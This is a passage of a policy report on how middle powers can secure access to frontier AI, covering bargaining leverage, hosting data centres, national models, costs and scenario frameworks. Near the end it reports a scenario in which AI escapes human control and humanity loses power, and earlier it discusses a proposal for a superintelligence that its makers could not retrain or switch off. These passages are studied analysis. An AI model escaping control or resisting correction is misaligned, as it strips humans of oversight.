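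In a second essay, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) argues that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on what each side could do without the other. Once a factory has built its operations around one model, it can't easily leave, and she argues that contracts won't protect it for long because circumstances change. The model would also need access to the company's processes, prices, trade secrets and correspondence, and she doubts that this information would stay local.

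Suppose AI saves a German machine-builder €10 million a year and the provider charges €3 million. If switching providers would cost €1 million a year, the provider can't raise its price by much more than that. After five years, when the model handles design, purchasing and maintenance, switching might cost €6 million a year. The provider could then charge almost €9 million, and nearly all of the benefit would go to California. Caffarra thinks this has already happened in Europe with app stores, where two companies set the terms for about two million apps.

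Caffarra's argument is strongest where a company relies on a single provider. Leicht's import paper recommends building the surrounding software so that a company can easily replace one model with another. This takes discipline, since tying the software closely to one model may give the best results. Caffarra points to open-weight models that have narrowed the gap with American ones. If they are good enough to switch to, European companies have a better alternative than her bleakest passages suggest, provided they remain able to switch.

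She also underestimates what contracts are worth. A German court can't make an American company break American export law, but it can enforce a claim against a data centre in Germany, so a host has more protection than a customer with only a subscription. Truth on the Market's *Bolted to the Floor, Not Written in the Clouds* makes a similar case for computing capacity on European soil, arguing that mutual dependence would improve Europe's position in talks about access.

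Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* argues that dependence need not mean subjection. Google made a lot of money from Europeans, but they got search, maps and email in return. Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich by joining global manufacturing and adopting foreign technology, while Mexico, Argentina and Brazil lost decades trying to replace imports. This is a good argument against refusing American AI, but it is less useful for deciding what to demand in return for accepting it. The comparison with email also looks too optimistic now that Washington has once withdrawn a frontier model worldwide.

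A narrower objection, made by Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, is that if Europe builds data centres for inference, it may end up subsidising American AI companies, because nobody else is large enough to fill them. Even DeepL, a German translation company that had advertised its use of its own servers, announced a partnership with Amazon in April 2026. Whether the objection holds depends on who pays. If Amazon pays for the building and the power, Europe is selling access to its grid, but if governments add tax breaks and cheap electricity, they are paying for the guarantee with money as well as grid access.

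The scenario *Europe 2031* recommends building data centres at wartime speed with American cloud companies in return for guaranteed access. *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast* responds that if the best models turn out to matter less than the scenario assumes, Europe will have spent billions and deepened its dependence on three American providers, which already supply 70% of its cloud infrastructure, according to ECFR's *Get over your X*. A government can limit this risk by starting with one site whose capacity it could rent to other users, and expanding only if the developer keeps its promises.

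### Retaliation and solidarity

The United States can respond to a threat about chips in other areas. Leicht lists tariffs, intelligence sharing and military support for Ukraine, and says that no clever AI policy solves this problem. A country that depends on American troops would need to be very sure of its partners before it stopped a chip shipment.

Middle powers have a poor record of solidarity. When the Trump administration put 50% tariffs on Brazil over the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro, most American allies stayed silent (Taipei Times, 2026). Allies might have more reason to defend the Netherlands, since Brazil holds none of the main chip chokepoints. But a country with good relations in Washington can usually gain more from a separate deal than from joining a fight. Leicht warns in *The Moonshot* that any coalition of these democracies would become more unstable each time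 a member left. He was writing about a jointly built model, but a joint embargo would have the same weakness.

ECFR expects an American backlash even against European efforts to build independent technology, and advises making concessions where necessary. Trading compute for access should provoke a weaker backlash, because it gives American companies something they want. A Norwegian site run by Microsoft would also benefit from the November chip rule's exemption for American companies, though Norway would have less control over it than over a site of its own.

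### When data centres become targets

During the US-Iran war that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. The centres served customers on different sides of international disputes, so the strikes could disrupt businesses that had nothing to do with the war.

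A host may therefore take on a military risk in exchange for its access guarantee. A data centre running American models is an attractive target for enemies of the United States, even if the host is neutral. Developers will also be warier of the Gulf, which had been one of the quickest places to build. Norway or Canada can offer more distance from that war, and a developer worried about losing a site has more reason to spread its computing among several countries. Hosts should settle in advance who pays for air defence and repairs, and whether they keep their access to the models while a damaged centre is down.

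### Threatening to turn to China

The post from the research group Forethought that imagined the United States producing 99% of world output also proposes a plan for avoiding that future. Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would support the United States against China but demand access to frontier AI in return, for their companies on equal commercial terms and for their armed forces. They would also build data centres, adopt AI widely and buy large stakes in the leading developers. If Washington still refused access, they would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

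Threatening to side with China would frighten Washington more than an embargo, because it would strengthen China as well as weaken America. It would also give the countries making the threat a buyer for their goods. But the threat only works if China would be a dependable supplier of frontier AI, and Beijing proposed export controls on AI technology in October 2026. Japan and South Korea would be strengthening a neighbour they rely on American forces to deter. It is barely conceivable that Taiwan would side with the government that claims its territory. American officials know all this, so they would probably discount the threat.

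Carrying out a threat to supply China's chip industry would also be hard to reverse, because a lithography machine delivered to Shanghai would stay there after Washington gave in. The countries involved would invite blame for spreading dangerous capability, which they hope to avoid. If suspected Chinese ties were enough for SK Telecom to lose its access to Mythos, openly making such a threat could end a country's access to every restricted American model.

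Middle powers can keep some options open without threatening to change sides. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align with each superpower on selected issues and mediate between their rules. Tran also finds that staying non-aligned is getting harder, because both superpowers are tied into the same supply chains. Such hedging can gain middle powers time and better terms, but it is unlikely to secure a frontier model that Washington has decided to withhold.

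Forethought's author worries that the United States might break even a good bargain once it had superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and therefore suggests that allies demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. Any American government would be very unlikely to agree to this. Using the switch would be an attack on a nuclear power and would destroy the service that the allies wanted back. A country that hosts a data centre and can legally cut its electricity has a milder version of the same power, and can restore the supply the next day.

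The second stage of the plan is to demand that American superintelligence be built to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. On an optimistic view, the United States would give up little by agreeing. It could still grow as rich as it liked and defend itself, and its allies would have less reason to resist it.

The author also makes a pessimistic case, which is more convincing. For the promise to be binding, the United States must be unable to break it by retraining the system, switching it off or building a stronger one. That means permanently giving political and military power to an AI, which most Americans might consider insane. Foreign inspectors would have to verify how developers had trained the system and also judge whether people and other AI systems could ever overpower it. Current inspection methods are far from able to support that judgment, which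 the author compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

The plan includes smaller requests that governments could make now, while they have more leverage than they may have later. Allies could ask to see the rules that developers set for how AI behaves inside the US government, and press for military AI designed to obey international law. A defence ministry in London or Tokyo that is buying a similar system could write both requirements into its contract.

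## What middle powers can build themselves

A government that can't rely on bargaining can build some AI capability of its own. It might spend a few million dollars adapting a free model to its language, or join others in spending hundreds of billions to match the American developers. The table lists six options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The cost ranges for the first four are orders of magnitude from Woodward and Rogoyski, and the last comes from Leicht.

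| Option | Rough cost | What it protects against | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National control of data | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data | Access to models |
| Adapted national models | Single-digit millions of dollars each | Neglect of local languages and needs | The supply of new models to adapt |
| Testing capacity and skilled staff | Tens of millions a year | Misjudging what a model can do | Access to models |
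| Running models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions | Loss of a foreign service | The gap with the frontier, and the supply of chips |
| Fast follower | Close to a frontier developer's costs, if it works independently | A long cut-off, or an end to foreign open-weight releases | A lag of some months |
| Jointly funded frontier model | About $500 billion over four years | Exclusion from the frontier | American pressure during construction |

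Suppose a country spends $10 million on data rules, $15 million on three adapted models, $30 million a year on testing and $150 million on computers to run models. The first year would cost $205 million, less than Leicht's joint project would spend in a day.

### Data, local models and testing

A law that makes companies store data inside a country doesn't necessarily give the country control of the data. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, point out that a foreign company may still manage and read data that never crosses the border. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, for example, keeps sensitive data in the emirate, on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, but the American company Oracle operates it. These details come from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government AI projects kept by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. For real control, Abu Dhabi would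 need a local operator, or at least the right and the skill to audit Oracle.

Engineers build an adapted national model by fine-tuning somebody else's open-weight model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen data, such as local-language texts or medical records. Ukraine is adapting Google's Gemma in this way. Ukraine's acting digital minister writes in the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer".

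The Tony Blair Institute considers it inefficient for most governments to build a national model from scratch, because the model soon falls behind and much of AI's value comes from how people use it. It would rather governments paid for datasets, tests and software tools, which also last longer. For example, a well-organised collection of Ukrainian court documents will still be useful when Google publishes a better Gemma and the engineers have to start again.

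Ukraine will still have to check each new version. Singh and Sengupta warn that updates can gradually change how a model behaves and bring in new foreign dependencies. A government that adapts a model only once may therefore lose the control it gained. Testers can catch such changes and tell a ministry before an emergency whether its fallback model is good enough. This is why Woodward and Rogoyski put testing and skilled staff on the same budget line.

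### Running a model at home

The cheapest protection against a cut-off is a good open-weight model on machines the country controls. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping a copy of the weights, along with the machines to run them, because a government that plans to download a model in a crisis may find it is no longer available.

They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 per chip, so $100 million would buy between 2,000 and 3,300 chips. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up all the memory of 20 chips that have 140 gigabytes each. If each copy of the model gets 32 chips, to leave room for users' requests, 2,000 chips could run about 60 copies, each serving many people at once. That might be enough for the main ministries and the companies that run the power grid, but it wouldn't come close to replacing every AI subscription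 in a country the size of France.

Woodward and Rogoyski think much defensive work, such as sorting security logs, deciding which flaws to patch first and reviewing code, doesn't need the best model. But they call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have something better.

The machines contain American chips. If Washington blocked their export, a cluster in Lyon would keep running, but its owner couldn't expand it or easily replace broken parts. A country could also license a stronger closed model and run it on the same machines if a developer agreed to provide the weights, but the developer wouldn't be obliged to supply the next version.

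### What national programmes have achieved

The CNAS index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184, in 67 countries, by June 2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). It counts projects that have government backing, a stated link to national strategy and substantial public money. But the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. Few of the other countries have disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars. These totals combine money already spent with plans that may never happen.

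More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so American companies take part in about half of all the projects. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between the index's April and August editions, which may mean that countries are becoming more independent or just that less is being disclosed. CNAS concludes that a country that builds data centres to escape American cloud companies still depends on American technology, but at a different layer.

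Infrastructure makes up 59% of the projects and data only 9%. Singh and Sengupta's formal model suggests why that balance could be a mistake. They score a country's data capacity D and computing capacity C from 0 to 1, and add a term θDC to its control over models, where θ measures how much the two reinforce each other. A country with 0.9 for computing and 0.1 for data gains 0.09θ, while one with 0.5 for each gains 0.25θ. The scores are abstract, and the index counts projects rather than money, but a government with many chips but no data of its own to train on has probably spent badly.

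**India** has concentrated on putting AI to use, accepting dependence on foreign hardware to reach people whom the leading models serve poorly. The government's IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about $1.14 billion, and by early 2026 its computing facility had 38,000 AI chips, all from American suppliers, according to Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*. The government-supported model Sarvam covers all 22 national languages, and patients in rural areas can use it through WhatsApp to get medical advice or book an appointment. India has also agreed to host a supercomputer with Emirati money and American chips, under Indian data rules.

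The **United Arab Emirates** has had far more money, reportedly putting $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. Its open-weight models include Falcon and the Arabic-language Jais. It first tried to work with both the United States and China. After the Biden administration restricted exports to it in 2023 because of its ties to Chinese technology companies, the UAE cut back those ties and moved closer to Washington.

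Joshi thinks that hosting American supercomputers and investing in American companies has secured the Emirates reliable access to frontier capability. This seems too generous, because her article appeared on 17 June 2026, five days after the Emirates lost Fable 5 along with everyone else.

**South Korea** trains large models from scratch. A group led by SK Telecom released A.X K1 in December 2025, after training it for about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. The model has 519 billion weights, uses 33 billion of them for each token, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active weight per token, which puts training at roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the 10^26 that Schwab and colleagues use as their threshold for a frontier developer.

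Korea now has engineers who have trained a large model from scratch. They would be valuable if foreign developers stopped publishing models, but they still need Nvidia's chips.

According to CNAS, the models in its index that governments have had built from scratch are all far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion weights. Some are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model does this better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta.

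### Why a fast follower may fail

A fast follower would stay much closer to the frontier than Apertus does, but staying only a few months behind saves little money. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer that reaches that level later can therefore use less computing for the final training run:

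| Months behind the leader | Share of the leader's computing needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 71% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 12 | 35% |
| 24 | 13% |

This calculation leaves out cheaper chips, which would help the follower, and the cost of experiments and staff. It also assumes the follower learns the better methods as soon as they exist. A developer that had to discover them itself would save less. A model therefore becomes fairly cheap to reproduce only once it is about a year old.

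A fast follower that does its own research also has a weak business. Leicht points out that its model is never the best on sale, even for a few months, so it can't earn back its costs the way the leaders do. The French developer Mistral's recent direction fits this. Brookings describes the company as expanding into selling European computing capacity and hosting other companies' models, while relying more on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers. Mistral, which Europeans most often call their champion, still develops models but seems to need other sources of income.

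A company that imitates frontier systems spends less than one that develops them, but it needs access to those systems. If American developers gave their best systems only to their own government and a few approved customers, a French company couldn't train on those systems' answers and might not even know what they could do. The American developers would also use their best coding agents for their own research, while outsiders would have only weaker ones. Chinese developers have followed closely so far, but nobody has yet tested how well imitation works when the leaders keep their best systems private for long.

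Leicht goes further and argues that a fast follower is a poor investment either way. If Washington restricts access to frontier AI and frontier AI is decisive, a second-best model won't help, and if access stays open, importing is cheaper. This argument leaves out the cases in between. During a trade dispute, for example, a country might lose access to ordinary commercial models for six months. A domestic follower would then be valuable in fields where a slightly older model would do.

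But an open-weight model stored domestically would give much the same protection for a tiny fraction of the price, unless foreign developers stopped publishing new ones. Leicht would encourage fast followers through ordinary economic policy, but he objects to making one the centre of a national strategy.

### A frontier model for $500 billion

Leicht's alternative is for several governments to build a real frontier developer together. His cost figures are informed guesses meant to show what a serious attempt would involve.

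| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class Nvidia chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep public support, such as help with energy bills | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented and repurposed computers for the early months | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity, grid improvements and power stations | 13 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
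| **Total** | **486–511** |

Two of his smaller figures look doubtful, though neither matters much in a total of $500 billion. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but paying each of them the $5–8 million a year he proposes would cost only $3–5 billion over four years. He probably allows too little for electricity. The chips would draw 5–6 gigawatts, or 44–53 terawatt-hours over a full year. His $3 billion for running costs would buy one such year of electricity at about $62 per megawatt-hour, although the chips would come into service gradually.

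A mistake about the chips would matter more, but other figures roughly support Leicht's estimate. Woodward and Rogoyski, relying partly on a consultancy, say that 100,000 chips need 130–180 megawatts, so 3 million would need 3.9–5.4 gigawatts. They put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion. At that price, Leicht's 5–6 gigawatts would cost $200–240 billion. He adds a premium because the project would have little experience and would be buying in a crowded market.

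Spread evenly over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year. Brookings says that EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, or 13.6% of EU GDP. This implies a GDP of about €14.7 trillion, or $17 trillion at Brookings's exchange rate, so the project would take about 0.7% of EU GDP each year if the EU paid for everything. The real share would be smaller, because the implied GDP is probably too low and because Canada and Australia, which Leicht considers the most likely partners, would pay too.

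European governments could afford that, but their plans so far are much smaller. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large AI data centres. It offered up to €10 billion of public money and hoped for at least €20 billion more from private investors. That €30 billion, about $35 billion, would pay for less than four months of Leicht's project. With about 100,000 chips each, seven gigafactories would have less than a quarter of the chips he thinks necessary.

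### What the project would still need from America

Building a rival to the American developers would require American help at the start. Leicht expects AI agents to do most of the work at a frontier developer in 2027, so researchers in Europe without good coding agents would fall behind colleagues in California who had them. The plan is for the rival to buy American agents for about 18 months, build its own coding agent as early as possible, and then use that to speed up everything else.

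The American companies might refuse. Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier models. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that another developer might accept the money because it didn't take the Europeans seriously. If none agreed, the project could start with Chinese open-weight agents, though he thinks this would make catching up even harder.

The chips are a bigger problem because the US government could block their export once it took the project seriously. Leicht proposes that the coalition respond by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment. Countries that used this threat to protect their chip supply couldn't also use it to bargain for American models, so the project would risk their best leverage as well as their money.

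The data centres would also have to open on time. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, and considers speed more important than energy prices or tax breaks. Scaled up to 5.5 gigawatts, the loss would be over $27 billion. The estimate is for a commercial data centre with paying customers, which the project would mostly lack at first. For researchers trying to catch up, the delay itself would matter more than the lost money.

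Postponing the decision would also be expensive. In the summer of 2026, Leicht estimated that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion, because chips would be harder to get, the leaders would be further ahead and the US government would be more alert. At that rate, the cost had reached about $600 billion by December, or nearly 0.9% of EU GDP a year. He imagines finance ministers agreeing to $600 billion only to learn that the project now needs $1 trillion. He offers no calculation for this, but the difficulty is real, since parliaments approve money slowly and frontier training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

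If everything went well, the project might have a frontier model about two years after launch. Leicht thinks that model would help for about three months before the project needed the next one. The project would also need customers, and he expects governments to keep subsidising it for some time. The $500 billion would therefore pay only for reaching the frontier, and staying there would require more money.

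Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen. He calls anything smaller "sovereignty theatre", at least in a world where frontier AI is decisive and the United States can't be trusted. guywj admires the essay but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. The worry is justified, because an older model kept on site can let a hospital keep working through a cut-off, even if it brings the country no closer to the frontier.

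### Two plans for sharing the work

ECFR proposes a club led by the EU, with members such as Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would share research on new approaches to AI, hoping to find one that costs less than the current method. France and Germany announced something similar in November 2025, hoping to attract public and private money and the backing of 30 leading researchers. Club members would also share computers. Canada, for instance, could use European gigafactories if it paid a reasonable contribution and opened its own machines to Europeans. The club would offer its technology to poorer countries as an alternative to American and Chinese AI.

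A new approach could change a middle power's position completely, and research costs much less than building a frontier developer. But ECFR accepts that even a cheaper method would probably improve with more computing power, and Leicht adds that a well-equipped American laboratory has a good chance of finding any such method first. If Europeans found and published it, the Americans could copy it and run it on many more chips. Sharing computers looks more dependable because it needs no breakthrough, but it would only redistribute existing capacity.

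Brookings recommends that middle powers leave general-purpose models mostly to others and concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and railways. American companies are less established there, and Europe, Japan and South Korea have the machines and the operating data. But China is a strong competitor and installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore recommends that they focus on markets where buyers care about who controls a system as well as what it costs. For example, a water company may refuse to buy a Chinese controller, however low its price.

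Governments would support the plan mainly as customers. Each would commit a fixed share of its purchases in certain fields to the group's products, and would let companies from other member countries compete for the orders. One per cent of EU public purchasing is €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. A company with a signed order from a national railway can borrow against it and start collecting data from real trains as soon as it delivers. But the railway may end up with a worse or more expensive system than it could have bought elsewhere. World Trade Organization rules also limit how far governments can favour some foreign suppliers over others, though Brookings proposes heavy use of the security exceptions.

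Middle powers could start with Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots, with investment from 44 companies and organisations. It expects to have a general model around fiscal year 2028 and one designed for robots around 2030. Its planned cluster would use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the project too would depend on American exports.

Brookings expects the whole plan to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and says existing European and national funds could supply only tens of billions. But unlike Leicht's project, it doesn't require a government to commit everything at the start. If the coalition stopped after two years, its members might still have better software for their railways, whereas a frontier project stopped at that point might leave little besides data centres with ageing chips.

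Washington could object even to this. In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter saying that countries couldn't combine Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The immediate target seems to have been a Chinese-led organisation, but Brookings notes that the wording is broad enough to cover a project among Japan, Korea and Europe. Reuters didn't know whether the department would send the letter.

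### Lessons from Airbus and Galileo

Leicht and Brookings both use Airbus as a model. Brookings contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European attempt to link cloud services through common standards. Airbus was a company with its own capital, binding orders from customers and responsibility for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X was organised as an association, with little capital and no product that any one organisation was responsible for, and after years of work it had produced no competitor to the American cloud companies.

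That lesson applies well to AI, because a company has to own the model, hire the engineers and answer for missed deadlines. ECFR's club doesn't yet have such a company, though joint research can continue without one for longer than product development can. Leicht also borrows the ownership arrangement. Governments would hold shares in the developer and lose them if they left early, and they could sell some to private investors if the company succeeded.

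The economics of aircraft apply less well to AI. An airliner can sell for decades, which gives its maker time to recover the cost of designing it. An AI model that took two years to build may be out of date within a few months of release. Loyal customers can't fully make up for this. An airline that buys a slightly worse aircraft can still fly passengers, but a manufacturer forced to use a much weaker model may lose business to competitors free to use better ones. Leicht would protect the project's home market only if its models were good enough.

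Europe built Galileo because it feared losing access to GPS, and the system cost far less than a frontier developer would. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the European, Russian and Chinese alternatives to GPS cost tens of billions of dollars combined. Leicht's project for a frontier developer would cost several times that total.

Galileo also had an easier goal. It had to provide accurate and reliable positions, and it stayed useful when GPS improved. A phone can use both systems together and carry on with one if the other fails. A good open-weight model on domestic machines resembles Galileo in this way more than the $500 billion project does. A hospital could use an American model on most days and switch to the local one during a cut-off, if its engineers had built the software to work with both.

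## How the best strategy depends on the pace of progress and the size of the gap

The closer an older model kept in reserve comes to doing the same work as the newest one, the better it protects a hospital. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment based a guide for middle powers on the size of this gap and the speed of frontier progress. They call the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives the frontier premium.

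### The four worlds

The pace of progress and the size of the gap combine to give four possible worlds. In the Carnegie paper, Chokepoint World has fast progress and a large gap, and the names of the other three suggest which combination each represents.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |

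In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group develops advanced systems that others can't easily copy. More compute brings dramatic gains, developers learn to block distillation and guard their research, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect American security agencies to push for limits on models with cyber and military abilities far beyond those of Mythos. Allied governments might get some access, but the public would get very little. The United States would gain most, along with any country that supplies it with something irreplaceable. Winter-Levy and colleagues therefore advise middle powers to find a place in the supply chain, or create some other mutual dependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

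Tiered Access would arise if progress slowed while the leaders stayed well ahead, perhaps because only they had enough chips. Countries on Washington's approved list would gain. The others would have time to negotiate, meet American security standards or develop AI together. If a joint developer needed two years to reach today's frontier, the frontier wouldn't have moved far by then.

In Transform or Die, cheap models improve almost as fast as the best ones, so nobody can withhold much capability from others. Countries whose companies and ministries reorganise quickly do best. In other countries, firms lose customers to faster competitors abroad, and jobs may disappear before governments can retrain people. Criminals also get strong models, which makes cyber defence urgent.

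Adopt for Advantage is the gentlest of the four scenarios. In it, good models are cheap and change slowly, and most of the profit goes to the businesses that use them. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* includes a similar scenario, "The Plateau", in which a shortage of training data limits progress, American investment stalls and Europe builds on open models that run locally. American investment has so far grown, though a plateau could still come.

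Nobody knows how long fast progress will last. Segal explains in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier laboratories think more computing power and data will keep improving models at a predictable rate. If they are right, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical.

The pace of progress and the size of the gap also influence each other. According to the Carnegie paper, scaling up compute can produce both rapid progress and an advantage for the leading country. Even if free models stay the same number of months behind, faster progress widens the gap in usefulness. If the best model becomes 20% more useful each year, a model four months behind is about 6% less useful. If usefulness quadruples each year, a model four months behind is 37% less useful.

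The premium also varies by use, so Denmark could be in one of these worlds for its hospitals and another for its banks. A single national strategy would then suit one of the two sectors badly.

### What holds up in most worlds

Winter-Levy and colleagues think leverage at a chokepoint is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those that threaten middle powers most. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the most dangerous outcomes. But they warn against waiting for certainty. Taiwan would be worse off today if it hadn't invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, and so would China if it hadn't built infrastructure for electric cars in the 2010s.

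Both examples are successes, but governments have also backed industries that failed. Taiwan took decades to build its chokepoint, which is far too slow for a country that starts in 2026 and finds itself in Chokepoint World. The advice is therefore most useful to countries that already hold a chokepoint and could lose it.

Such leverage may last, though. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that leading powers will keep depending on outside resources and other countries, even as their lead over middle powers grows. A chokepoint can also lie outside the chip industry. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht recommends looking for a sector that stands between AI progress and its real-world effects. For example, a country that makes the best robot arms could profit no matter which model controls them.

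### Chatham House's four pathways

Chatham House sets out four pathways to more control over AI, based on what a country is able to do. It takes no position on which future is likely, so the third column of the table is this report's judgement of which future each pathway suits.

| Pathway | Example | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in part of the supply chain | Netherlands, Taiwan | Large premium, with the speciality already in place | The technology may move on |
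| Align with one superpower | United Arab Emirates | Large premium, with a reliable patron | Little room to object if the patron changes its mind |
| Share costs and decisions with others | EU | Slow progress | Members may disagree |
| Hedge between suppliers | Japan, Singapore | Small premium, with several good suppliers | High costs, and suspicion from all sides |

A country that specialises has to keep control of the AI companies it builds. Chatham House calls Google's purchase of DeepMind, for more than $500 million, a major strategic loss for Britain. It recommends concentrating money on one or two areas and giving governments the power to block foreign takeovers of important AI companies.

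Aligning with a patron makes little sense if free models are nearly as good as the patron's, because the country gives up freedom for something it could download. If the patron's models are much better, Chatham House recommends getting the terms in writing, including when the patron may suspend access. The country should also keep enough engineers to be able to leave. But the Emirates had aligned and still lost access when Washington withdrew Fable 5 in June.

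Sharing takes time, because several governments have to agree on what to buy and who pays. Chatham House thinks small groups could manage this more easily than the EU. The Nordic countries, for instance, could build data centres together, taking advantage of their cool climate.

Governments can hedge only if they have real alternatives. Chatham House recommends that they buy systems compatible with several suppliers' products, arrange a replacement supplier in advance, and pay for full independence only in areas such as defence and essential infrastructure.

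RUSI's *Middle Powers and the Illusion of a Post-America Middle East* describes how the UAE and Saudi Arabia work with China and Russia while keeping their alliance with Washington. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, a Chinese AI initiative, according to RUSI. Working with both sides is easier while neither superpower insists on a choice. In Chokepoint World, Washington could demand loyalty in return for a model that nobody else sells.

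### When adoption is enough

Leicht and Ball argue that middle powers should stop worrying about "a race they were never going to win" and compete on how well their governments and economies use frontier AI. Owning the best model helps a country little if its companies and ministries don't know how to use it. Many middle powers have capable bureaucracies and industries, which they can redesign without first spending hundreds of billions on training models.

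A rough calculation shows how far wider adoption could make up for a weaker model. Microsoft estimates that 47.8% of working-age people in France used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 31.3% in the United States. If a country's benefit were the share of users multiplied by the usefulness of the model, France would match the United States with a model 65% as useful. South Korea, at 37.1%, would need one 84% as useful. Real benefits depend far more on what people do with AI, but the calculation shows why a small gap in usefulness favours countries with wider adoption and why a large gap can cancel their advantage.

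Leicht and Ball want middle powers to import frontier AI, so their strategy depends on lasting access to it. How to secure that access is the first question they leave open, ahead of how to reform public services, which economic bottlenecks to occupy, and how to support citizens as income shifts from workers to capital and out of the country. Their paper appeared in February 2026, two months before the limited release of Mythos.

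If the gap between frontier and open-weight models is small, losing access to a frontier model does modest damage, because a company can switch to an open-weight one. A large gap is tolerable while access lasts. Relying on foreign frontier models fails as a strategy when the gap is large and access ends. A large gap also makes losing access more likely, because it gives Washington more reason to restrict the model.

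RUSI's version of the argument, which Wired-Gov published, is weaker if frontier models are much more useful than near-frontier ones. It assumes that near-frontier models are good enough for most uses. If they aren't, the argument fails even if foreign developers never cut off access.

Some adoption work stays useful even if a country loses access to a foreign model. A ministry that has organised its records and trained its staff can use both with another model. Delay is also risky. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* describes a future in which countries neglect to secure chips and data centres until demand becomes painfully obvious. In that scenario, China then offers to build the infrastructure, and the countries become locked into Chinese technology.

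### A race that middle powers can't join

Adoption would matter much less in the world that Amadori and co-authors modelled in 2025. They assume that no international agreement stops dangerous AI development, and they focus on a scenario of rapid progress in which AI does most AI research. The country with the best AI then improves it fastest, so its lead keeps growing until it can overpower every other country. The United States and China know this, so they race to develop superintelligence with heavy state support.

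The paper describes three ways such a race could end. The superpower that is behind may realise it is about to lose for good and attack the leader's AI programme, starting a highly destructive war. The AI may escape human control, and humanity may die out or permanently lose power. Or one superpower may win and keep control of its AI, leaving every other country dependent on its goodwill.

Middle powers can't compete in this race, and none of them can stop it alone. They can support one superpower and hope it wins, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron has to win the race, avoid a major war, keep control of its AI and then respect its ally's sovereignty. Even if the chances of these were 60%, 70%, 80% and 80% respectively, the wager would succeed only about 27% of the time. The percentages are invented, but the patron is less likely to do all four than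 any one of them.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the leader can use its advantage to widen its lead. If a developer's AI is twice as capable as its rival's and both double their capability every six months, the leader stays twice as capable. If its better AI lets it double every three months instead, while the rival still takes six, it will be eight times as capable as the rival after a year. Without this effect, a superpower that is behind has less reason to start a war, because it can expect to catch up. The authors say outcomes are much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research, though they expect middle powers and democracies to face particular risks then too.

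The best open models have so far moved closer to the frontier in their ability to carry out cyberattacks, which counts against the idea that a lead reinforces itself. But developers have only begun to hand their research to AI, so this is weak evidence about what happens later.

The analysis assumes that governments won't coordinate, less as a prediction than as a way to study where a race without an agreement would lead. Still, recent diplomacy gives little reason to expect coordination. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed on nothing significant when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing had announced that September is a start, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

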